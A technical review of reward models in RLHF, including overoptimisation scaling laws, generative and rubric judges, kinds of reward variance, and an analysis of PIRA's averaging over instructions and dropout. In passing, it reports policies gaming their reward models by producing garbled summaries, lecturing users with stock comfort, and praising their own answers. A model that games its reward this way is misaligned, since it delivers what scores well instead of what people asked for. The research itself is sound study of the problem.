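# Reward models guided by explicit criteria, and averaging to reduce reward variance in RLHF

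## How reward models work and what reward variance means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. A training run produces too many answers for people to rate, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Any mistakes in those scores therefore directly affect the policy's training.

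An ordinary reward model returns one number per answer and gives no reasons. Researchers have tried to make that number more dependable in two ways. One is to state the criteria for a good answer in words, written either by people for the reward model or by the model itself. The other is to average several judgements of the same answer, which reduces the effect of random variation in any single judgement. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) combines the two most directly, by giving an ordinary reward model written instructions and averaging its scores over different instructions. PIRA borrows these instructions from newer judges that write out an assessment, but its own reward model still returns only a number.

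### From preference pairs to a trained policy

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* described a simple version of this method in 2020. About 80 contractors read Reddit posts and picked the better of two summaries of each. OpenAI trained a reward model on those choices, then trained a summariser to score higher under that model. A summariser with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, beat one with 12 billion that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

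InstructGPT, the OpenAI system described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), extended the method from summaries to general requests. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers to get a starting policy. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt in a further set. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The last stage, reinforcement learning, needed prompts but no human labels. The human judgments were noisy. Two contractors who had labelled training data agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time, and labellers in a separate group agreed with each other about 77% of the time.

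To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It ties the probability that a person prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$, given the prompt $x$, to the gap between their scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of one point means 73%, and a gap of two points 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made, averaged over the dataset $D$ of comparisons:

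$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D}\;\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it, and the zero point is arbitrary. InstructGPT's developers set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the example answers written by contractors averaged zero.

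The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer turns the network's internal representation of a text into predictions for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The new one, a small layer called the value head, turns the same representation into a single number, the score. The value head starts from random weights, so it learns to score texts from the comparisons alone.

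Then comes the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the goal of this stage as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have drifted from those of the starting model; it is zero when the two are identical. The KL penalty charges the policy for that drift at a price $\lambda$. There is a good reason to charge for it, since the reward model learned from answers close to those of the starting model and is less reliable further away.

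Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of two training methods that recur in this literature, samples an answer and obtains its reward. Another network, the value function, predicts that reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. The value function is separate from the reward model's value head. PPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy.

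Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value function. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and measures each against the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and leaves the middle two alone. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and put the KL penalty into the training loss, whereas InstructGPT subtracted it from the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links the large groups to the formula, in which an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

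A reward model can also improve answers without policy training. In best-of-n selection, one samples $n$ answers, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This too moves the output away from the starting model, by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples. Best-of-n is convenient for experiments because the experimenter can use this formula to set the strength of the optimisation exactly.

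### What happens when the policy chases the score too hard

Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. OpenAI trained several summarisers with different KL penalties to test how far they could optimise a policy against the reward model before this happened. In one test post, a 28-year-old asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The summary from the most strongly optimised policy begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends in swearing. Training had pushed the policy towards a high score, but no reader would choose that summary.

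Measuring the effect with human raters is expensive because every stage of every run needs fresh ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost with a method that later work has often copied. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

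The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how soon the proxy's flaws lower it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still held at 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons scarcely beat chance. The KL penalty worked much like stopping the run early and did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

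They also offered a toy model that matters for everything to do with averaging. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$. Someone who selects answers with high proxy scores then gets, on average, only a fraction of the apparent gain in gold score, and the fraction is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The rest of the optimisation selects responses that score well because of noise. In this model, more optimisation never lowers the gold score, but it raises the gold score by less than the proxy score. The gold score did fall in the experiments, so either the noise was less well behaved than the model assumes, or the proxies made errors of some other kind.

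Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule for the effect of the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean rule. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. They prove that this is an upper bound for any method of fitting the reward model, and they construct cases that come close to it. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for growth with $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for growth with $M$. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence supports slow growth more strongly than it supports the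 exact square root. The trend also held when they sampled the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed a third of them.

If we ignore the constants, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only about 40%. A KL budget much larger than $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues worked with best-of-n and an idealised form of policy training, so a full training run on human preferences has yet to be tried.

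### Kinds of reward model, and how criteria entered

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) sorts reward models by where the score comes from. Discriminative models, which the rest of this text calls scalar reward models, compute the score with a value head. Generative reward models, or judges, write text, and the score or preference is taken from that text. A hybrid of these two types writes a critique and then passes it to a value head. The survey's remaining class, implicit rewards, derives a score from the policy's own probabilities. These methods don't need a separate reward model, but they tend to score answers less well.

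Another choice is whether the reward model judges answers one at a time or in pairs. Pointwise judging gives each answer its own score. Pairwise judging picks the better of two answers, which is often easier, but the results are awkward to train on because PPO and GRPO need a number for every answer. Comparing every pair in a group of 64 answers takes 2,016 judgments, compared with 64 for pointwise scoring.

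In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used written criteria to generate preference labels, so that they could train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They showed a language model a conversation, two possible replies (A and B) and one written principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful reply. They used the probabilities the model gave to A and B as labels for training an ordinary scalar preference model. Each comparison used one principle drawn at random from a set of 16. They report that this mixture made the preference model "notably more robust" than a single principle did, though they describe the difference only qualitatively. This is an early example of combining criteria and averaging in one system, three years before PIRA. The principles were used only to produce the labels, and the finished preference model scored replies without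 a principle in its input.

Two findings from that work recur in later research. First, when the labelling model reasoned in writing before choosing, it almost always gave its choice a probability near 100%, and Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Second, written principles did not prevent overoptimisation. Policies trained for too long lectured the user or closed with stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

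The next step was to have the reward model do the writing itself. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In a second version, the model first wrote out a step-by-step check of the solution. In one of their examples, a man cancels a $60 cable package and buys Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 *each* with 20% off for the bundle. The proposed solution treats $10 as the price of both services together, so it prices the bundle at $8 and concludes that he saves $42 instead of $34. A scalar model gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. The second version caught the error in its written check, and its score, averaged over many such checks, was 0.0015. When Zhang and colleagues used the verifier to pick among a model's candidate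 solutions, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. They called their method GenRM, an abbreviation that now often refers to generative reward models in general, including those of Mahan and colleagues (2024), who also took the score from the probability of a token that names the answer.

Unlike arithmetic problems, most requests to a chatbot have no right answer. For these requests, *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* kept the value head and fed it a critique that the same model had just written. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test set of answer pairs with a known better answer, by 4.65 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 for one with 70 billion. Such training usually relied on critiques from a stronger model. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed that need in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*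 with a method called Critic-RM. Their model writes several critiques of each answer, each with a rough grade, and the developers keep only those whose grades agree with the human preference. Training first emphasizes writing critiques, then gradually shifts to predicting the reward. Accuracy rose by 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and judges.

A free-form critique can wander or fixate on whatever the model happens to notice. In *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead had the model name a criterion, write a scale for it, and then score both answers on that scale. (They call the scale a rubric, but elsewhere, and in the rest of this report, a rubric is a whole list of criteria.) They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model with no special training, combining the verdicts from one to nine criteria. Accuracy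 rose with more criteria, by 11.63% on reasoning questions. The model got worse when they then fine-tuned it on its own successful judgements, which they attributed to unnoticed errors in the intermediate steps.

Their method, SyncPL, deals with this by producing four scorings per criterion and discarding those that disagree with the majority. It also teaches the model to start with the criteria that most sharply separate the two answers. A final version joins the criteria into one long chain of reasoning in which the model sometimes reconsiders a verdict. It follows the example of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before they answer, and was part of a wider move in 2025 towards reward models that do the same. This version agreed with human preferences 84.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a general model almost nine times its size.

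### One request, four judges

For example, a user might ask for "a friendly two-sentence note asking my neighbour to keep her dog quiet after 10 pm".

Answer A reads: "Hi Maria, I hope you and Biscuit are well. Could you please keep Biscuit quiet after 10 pm, as the barking wakes me up?"

Answer B reads: "Hi Maria, Biscuit is such a lovely dog, so full of life! I have not been sleeping well lately. A calmer evening now and then would mean the world to me. Thank you for being a wonderful neighbour!"

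| Judge | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scalar model | The request and one answer, joined end to end | A: 1.2; B: 1.9 |
| Scalar model with an instruction | "Score how fully the reply meets the request, including any limit on length", then the request and one answer | A: 1.6; B: 1.1 |
| Free-form judge (pairwise) | The request, both answers, and "Explain which reply is better, then choose" | "B is warmer, but it has four sentences and never mentions 10 pm." Verdict: A |
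| Rubric judge (pointwise) | The request, one answer, and a list: asks for quiet after 10 pm (3 points), has two sentences (2), is friendly (1) | A: yes, yes, yes, 6 of 6; B: no, no, yes, 1 of 6 |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, the plain model's scores imply a 67% chance that a person would prefer B. The scores don't show why B rated higher. The model may have learned that people like warmth, or only that they like length. Length is a realistic explanation because labellers in OpenAI's summarisation work tended to favour longer summaries, and the policies drifted to the longest length allowed.

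The instruction in the second row changes the text that the value head works from, and here it reverses the ranking, though it may not always do so. An instruction helps only as far as training has tied the scores to it, so Xue places instructions before the answers both during and after training. The free-form judge gives a reason that a person can check, but its criteria aren't fixed, so another run might emphasize warmth and pick B. The rubric judge scores fixed criteria, and its output shows exactly where B lost points, but somebody still had to decide that tone deserves one point in six.

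### Three things called variance

Papers on reward models use "variance" for at least three quantities, and advice that suits one of them can be harmful for another.

The simplest kind of reward variance occurs when the same reward model scores the same answer more than once. A plain scalar model always gives the same text the same score, but the scores from a judge that writes out its evaluation vary a good deal, because each run samples different words. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a solution contained an algebra slip, and the verifier gave it an average score of 0.438 over many written checks. Some checks probably caught the slip while others passed the solution, so a single check would have been about as likely to miss the slip as to catch it. A scalar model that takes instructions has the same kind of variation, because rewording an instruction can shift the score. PIRA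 averages over instructions for this reason.

A second kind of variation appears when developers retrain the reward model with a different random start or a different sample of comparisons. One training run might score answer B 0.7 points above answer A, and the next might score it 0.2 points below. Someone using a single scalar model can't see this variation, because that model gives the same answer the same score every time. Repeatable scores therefore don't prove that a reward model is reliable. Developers can observe the variation only by training several models, as work on ensembles does, and comparing the gaps between answers. They can't compare raw scores, because each model's zero point is arbitrary.

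Both kinds are scoring noise, meaning that the score changes while the answer stays the same. Reward spread, by contrast, is the variance of the reward across the different answers that the policy gives to one prompt, or equivalently half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such answers. Razin and colleagues call it "reward variance", which is easy to confuse with scoring noise, but a policy cannot learn without reward spread. In GRPO, for example, if every answer in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the signal for that prompt disappears.

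Razin and colleagues prove more generally that when reward spread is low, the objective is almost flat around the starting policy. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the spread raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in spread makes the minimum time ten times longer. This holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, because correctly ranked answers can still have nearly equal scores. For example, a reward model that scored answer A at 1.001 and answer B at 1.000 would rank them correctly but give the policy very little signal to learn from.

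They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the gold standard, and put all the reward models on a common scale. Five proxies had spreads between 0.314 and 0.630 and ranked the policy's own answers correctly 59% to 66% of the time. A sixth ranked every pair correctly, but they had reduced its spread to 0.111. The policy trained on this sixth model improved more slowly, by the gold standard, than policies trained on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even worked better than training on the gold reward directly. Across the runs, spread correlated at 0.83 with the early gain in gold reward, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. An average of spread and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

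High reward variance is not enough on its own, though. One public reward model produced the highest variance for every policy tested and the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise with that score. In longer runs, too, the gold reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on a proxy, and it sometimes fell.

A standard identity shows how noise and spread combine. Let $s$ be a single judgement of an answer $y$ drawn from the policy, and $\bar{s}(y)$ the average of all the judgements that $y$ could receive. Then

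$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_y\big(\bar{s}(y)\big)}_{\text{reward spread}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid y)\big]}_{\text{scoring noise}}$$

Averaging $k$ independent judgements of each answer divides the scoring noise by $k$ and leaves the reward spread unchanged. In the toy model of Gao and colleagues, when the noise is as large as the true differences between answers, half of any apparent gain is real. With four independent judgements per answer, the real share rises to 80%, and with sixteen, to 94%. These improvements depend heavily on the judgements being independent. If every judge favours long, warm notes, each will overrate answer B. That error is then part of $\bar{s}(y)$, so it counts as reward spread, the policy learns from it, and averaging more of the same judges does not remove it.

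## Averaging one reward model's scores over several instructions

A plain scalar reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so averaging repeated runs helps only if something changes between them. PIRA, which Xue released in November 2025 and published in the *Findings of EACL* in March 2026, changes both the instruction in front of the answer and which parts of the value head it randomly switches off.

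### Telling the reward model its task

Nothing in a scalar model's usual input indicates that the task is scoring. Xue argues that the model, whose value head starts from random weights, then has to learn from the comparisons both what scoring is and how to do it well, which takes more data than it should. PIRA therefore puts an instruction $t$ first. If $h$ is the language model without its last layer, $g$ is the value head, and $[t;x;y]$ is the instruction, question and answer joined in that order, the score is

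$$r(x,y \mid t) = g\big(h([t;x;y])\big)$$

A language model drafted the ten instructions and people then revised them. One is to judge whether the answer shows a sound grasp of facts and reasoning, and whether any of it is speculative, misleading or at odds with what is known. Another is to judge how clear and concise the answer is, and whether its style makes it easier or harder to read. These two cover truthfulness and clarity, and others cover only relevance or logical flow, although Xue describes each instruction as a holistic rubric. A few do call for an overall judgment. One of these also requests a short paragraph each on the answer's strengths, weaknesses and risks, which a model with a value head can't write. That request can affect the score only by changing the internal representation that the value head takes as input.

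Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. For each comparison, the training program draws one of the ten instructions at random and places it before both answers. The human label stays the same whichever instruction is drawn. If people preferred a well-written answer with a small factual error to a clumsy but correct one, training pushes the model to score the well-written answer higher under the truthfulness instruction, just as strongly as under the clarity instruction. Over many examples the model learns to predict overall preference whatever the instruction is, so the ten scores probably differ less than the instructions themselves do. Xue sees the instructions as complementary perspectives but reports no results for individual instructions, so it is unknown whether the truthfulness instruction makes the model any better at catching false statements.

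An earlier system, *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), tied the score more tightly to the criteria. It trained a scalar reward model whose input ended with a list of principles. A language model first chose between two answers under each principle separately. Each training example then listed several randomly drawn principles, some of them reversed, so that "answer the question succinctly" might become "avoid answering the question". The label came from the listed principle that separated the two answers most sharply. The same two answers could get opposite labels under different lists, so the reward model had to use the list to predict the label. During policy training, Sun and colleagues put three random principles into each input and took a single score, so the criteria varied from prompt to prompt but no scores were averaged. When the policy learned to praise its own answers, they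 added a principle against self-praise and kept the same reward model, and they report that this worked well.

### Scoring with several instructions and dropout rates

To score an answer, PIRA runs it through the language model once under each of $K$ instructions. For each instruction it then runs the value head $M$ times with dropout, which sets a random share of a network's units to zero. Developers normally use dropout only in training, to stop a network from depending too heavily on any one unit. The final reward is the mean of all the results:

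$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{KM}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g^{(\delta_m)}\big(h([t_k;x;y])\big)$$

The dropout rate $\delta_m$ is the probability of setting a unit to zero, and PIRA draws it uniformly between 0.1 and 0.4. The main experiments used $K=6$ and $M=12$, which gives 72 scores per answer. During scoring, dropout acts only on the small value head, so the large network runs six times per answer instead of 72.

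Take the two notes to the neighbour from earlier, where answer A is the short direct request and answer B the warm but vague one. The scores under three instructions might look like this:

| Instruction | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge truthfulness | 1.3 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Judge whether it does what the user wanted | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Judge clarity and concision | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
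| Mean | 1.47 | 1.13 | 0.33 |

With the first instruction alone, B would have come out slightly ahead. The mean puts A ahead by a third of a point.

### How much noise the double average removes

Suppose that each of the 72 numbers is a sum of three parts:

$$r_{k,m} = \mu + a_k + e_{k,m}$$

Here $\mu$ is the answer's long-run average score. The term $a_k$ is the deviation due to instruction $k$, with variance $s_t^2$, and $e_{k,m}$ is the deviation due to one dropout pass, with variance $s_m^2$. All the deviations are independent. Averaging $M$ passes under one instruction divides the dropout variance by $M$ but leaves $a_k$ as it was, because every one of those passes contains the same $a_k$. What remains is $s_t^2 + s_m^2/M$. Averaging over $K$ instructions then divides the whole of that by $K$:

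$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \frac{s_t^2 + s_m^2/M}{K}$$

If both variances equal 1, the results are:

| Instructions $K$ | Dropout passes $M$ | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.18 |

Seventy-two independent judgements would have reduced the variance to 0.03. The variance of the double average is well above that because it uses only six independent instructions, and more dropout cannot compensate for having so few.

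*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) derives a fuller formula of the same kind for evaluations that use language models as judges. Repeating a call with one prompt reduces only the noise between repetitions. Reducing the effect of wording requires several wordings. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges on ten questions, using two prompts with the same meaning, 20 times each. For several questions, the majority verdict depended on the prompt, which repeating a single prompt could not have revealed.

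Part of the instruction variance is harmless. An instruction may raise every answer's score by the same amount, and this shift cancels when training compares answers to one another, as GRPO does. It cancels only if all answers to a prompt are scored under the same $K$ instructions. Drawing fresh instructions for each answer would turn these shifts into noise in the comparison. Averaging is useful for reducing deviations that change which answer wins, as the truthfulness instruction does in the last column of the table of the two notes.

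Differences between a reward model's scores under different instructions may not be noise. Messing requires that prompt variants measure the same thing, with the task or rubric held fixed and only the wording changed. PIRA's instructions don't appear to meet that condition, since truthfulness and clarity are different qualities. Averaging the scores partly weights these qualities, so a set with two instructions about clarity and one about truth would count clarity twice. Treating the disagreements as noise is defensible for PIRA because the shared labels in its training pull the scores under all ten instructions towards one target. It would be a mistake for a model like SALMON's, which learns to give different scores under different principles.

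Research on judges that write their assessments suggests that the choice of prompt is a fairly small source of variation. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the prompting strategy accounted for 1.2% of the variance in scores, the identity of the judge for 8.7%, and the particular combination of the two for 5.6%. Similarly, in Messing's test on 141 answers from a safety benchmark, prompt wording by itself accounted for under 0.5% of the variance, the choice of judge for 43.8%, and the combination of wording and judge for 12.4%. Using three prompts with three judges cut the standard error by 49%, but took nine judgements per answer instead of one. Going up to five prompts and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, and took 120 judgements per answer.

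Messing's percentages describe the uncertainty in a benchmark's average score, so they don't directly apply to a scalar model's score for one answer. Still, they make it likely that rewording the instruction to one model captures only a small part of the variation that changing the model would produce.

### What averaging over dropout adds

The second average in PIRA comes from Monte Carlo dropout, for which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) gave a theoretical justification in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. They ran a network many times with dropout switched on, then used the mean output as the prediction and the spread of the outputs as a measure of the network's uncertainty. PIRA uses only the mean. Gal and Ghahramani argued that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a distribution over possible weights, whereas ordinary training settles on one set.

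If the value head is a single linear layer, one can work out exactly where that mean is heading. The dropout-free score is $b + \sum_i w_i u_i$, where the $u_i$ are the units of the internal representation and the $w_i$ are their weights. Standard software sets each unit to zero with probability $\delta$ and multiplies the surviving ones by $1/(1-\delta)$ to compensate. With $z_i = 1$ for a unit that survives and 0 otherwise, the average score is

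$$\mathbb{E}\left[b + \sum_i w_i u_i \frac{z_i}{1-\delta}\right] = b + \sum_i w_i u_i \frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta} = b + \sum_i w_i u_i$$

This is the score without dropout, whatever the dropout rate, so drawing a different rate for each pass doesn't change it. For example, suppose two units contribute 2 and 1 to the score and the dropout rate is one half. The four equally likely results are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and their mean is 3, the score the head would produce with dropout off.

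For a linear head, then, averaging over dropout passes removes only noise that dropout added, and switching dropout off removes all of it. In the worked figures above, averaging over six instructions gives a variance of 0.17 without dropout and 0.18 with twelve dropout passes per instruction.

A value head with non-linear layers could behave differently, because the average of a non-linear function generally differs from the function of the average. Xue calls PIRA's head lightweight but doesn't specify its layers. If they are all linear, the scaling rule stays exact even for several in a row, as *Maxout Networks* (2013) points out. Older work suggests that the difference would be small even with non-linear layers. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) compared the exact average over all dropout patterns with a single scaled pass, using non-linear networks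 small enough to list every pattern, and found very similar error rates.

The spread that PIRA discards would have been hard to interpret. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2020) derives the variance for a single linear layer and finds that it depends on the dropout rate and the sizes of the layer and its output, but not on the amount of training data. For example, raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 in a layer of 500 units quadruples the variance. Verdoja and Kyrki also trained such layers on two datasets, one with ten times the standard deviation of the other. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the output variance was 0.058 for the first and 0.076 for the second, close to the 0.050 that the formula gives for both. Close agreement among dropout passes is therefore not evidence that a reward model was trained on enough comparisons.

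### What each step contributed

Xue added PIRA's parts one at a time to a reward model built on LLaMA3-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher. HH-cleaned is a cleaned version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and SHP comes from Reddit votes.

| Version | $K$ | $M$ | HH-cleaned accuracy (%) | SHP accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
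|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scalar model | – | – | 64.3 | 67.2 | 2.1 |
| With an instruction | – | – | 73.0 | 69.2 | 1.6 |
| With averaging over instructions | 4 | – | 73.9 | 69.5 | 1.1 |
| With averaging over dropout as well | 4 | 4 | 75.1 | 70.2 | 0.8 |
| Full PIRA | 6 | 12 | 75.5 | 70.5 | 0.7 |

PIRA improved this model's score on HH-cleaned by 11.2 points, 8.7 from the instruction alone and 2.5 from all the averaging combined. On SHP, the instruction added 2.0 points and the averaging 1.3, for a total of 3.3. HH-cleaned was the dataset where PIRA helped this model most, and the gains on the other five ranged from 1.8 to 5.4 points.

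The training setup may explain why adding one or two sentences made so much difference. Xue trained the language model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The learning rate for these matrices was $10^{-6}$, 500 times lower than for the value head, and training lasted two epochs. This probably did little to adapt the model's internal representations to the task, which would make the input text matter a great deal. The effect of data size supports this explanation. PIRA's advantage was largest with 100 to 1,000 comparisons (9 points at 500, on the original HH data) and narrowed from about 10,000 upwards, though it didn't disappear.

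A plain model with more thorough training or a better starting point might therefore close part of the gap. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, found that model size and initialisation affected performance most. It recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling, whereas Xue started from general pretrained models.

It is unclear what the standard deviations in the last column of the table measure, because Xue describes them in one place as those of the predicted rewards and in another as those of accuracy. The standard deviation of the rewards would measure scoring noise directly, while that of accuracy would measure how much the results varied across the experiments' three random seeds, including the effect of retraining. A standard deviation from only three runs is very uncertain. If the results are normally distributed,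 as is usually assumed, a drop as large as the one from 2.1 to 0.7 would occur by chance in about one comparison in ten even if averaging had no effect.

Xue also varied $K$ and $M$ separately. Going from one instruction to six raised accuracy on HH-cleaned from 73.2% to 74.4% and lowered the standard deviation from 1.8 to 1.2. If the deviation were all independent noise from the instructions, it would have fallen to 0.7, so much of it must come from elsewhere or be shared by them. Going from one dropout pass to twelve raised accuracy from 72.9% to 74.2% and lowered the standard deviation from 1.9 to 1.0. The direction is consistent, but the individual steps are too small to trust. For example, four instructions score 73.9% with a deviation of 1.1 in the table above, but 73.5% with a deviation of 1.5 in the separate test.

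One result is hard to reconcile with the argument that, for a linear head, the dropout average can at best match the dropout-free score. Adding four dropout passes to four instructions raised accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%. The value head may be non-linear, or the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. The version without dropout averaging may also have already used a single pass with dropout on. The separate test doesn't settle the question because it starts from one dropout pass. A comparison with dropout explicitly off at the same $K$ would have.

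### Giving the rival methods the same instruction

Xue compared PIRA with two other ways of making a reward model steadier. The first comes from *Thomas*, in which Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wanted a text generator to learn a user's preferences from as few questions as possible. Their main method was Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible reward function at random and optimises for it, so that the generator keeps exploring. They used averaging only in some of the other variants they tried. In one, they added dropout at a rate of 0.25 after every layer of the reward model and took the mean of four passes. They tested everything on synthetic functions, with no human preferences or real language. Xue used the four-pass variant as the "Thomas" baseline. Unlike PIRA's value-head dropout, it needs a full run of the model for every pass.

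The second rival is WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models into one model. Xue's version averaged three checkpoints of a single training run, from the end of the first, second and third epochs. Xue tested both methods with and without PIRA's instructions. These are the mean accuracies, in per cent, over six preference datasets:

| Base model | Plain | Thomas | WARM | Thomas with instructions | WARM with instructions | PIRA |
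|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.7 | 65.6 | 66.2 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.1 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 65.6 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.5 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.6 | 69.5 | 69.8 |

PIRA beats the plain model by 4.0 to 6.3 points. Giving WARM the instructions too cuts PIRA's lead over it to at most 0.5 points, and WARM is ahead by 0.1 points on the smallest model. PIRA beats Thomas with instructions by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The three methods average in quite different ways but score similarly when they all have instructions, so most of PIRA's advantage over ordinary reward models comes from the instruction. Dropout averaging without an instruction changed the mean by only −0.1 to 0.5 points.

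WARM with instructions also needs only one model run per answer, compared with six for PIRA. On the larger Llama-2-13B, PIRA scored 71.8% and the plain model scored 66.9%, but Xue doesn't report results on that model for the competing methods with instructions.

### Training a policy against the averaged score

Xue tested how well a reward model holds up when a policy is optimised against it, which accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't measure. The test used PPO, with Qwen2.5-1.5B for both the policy and the reward model, and a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B as the gold standard. The data came from AlpacaFarm, a set of simulated and human preferences for RLHF research. Training ran for 2,500 steps with a KL coefficient of only 0.0005, which left the policy nearly free to drift from the reference model.

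With the plain reward model, the policy's KL divergence spiked and its reward climbed quickly, while the gold reward rose at first and then declined, which is the overoptimisation pattern Gao and colleagues described. With PIRA, the divergence stayed bounded and the gold reward kept rising to the end of training. Xue also ran PPO with the Thomas baseline plus instructions, and again reports the better outcome for PIRA. This second comparison is more informative about averaging because both reward models have an instruction and differ mainly in how they average, whereas the first mixes the effects of the instruction and the averaging.

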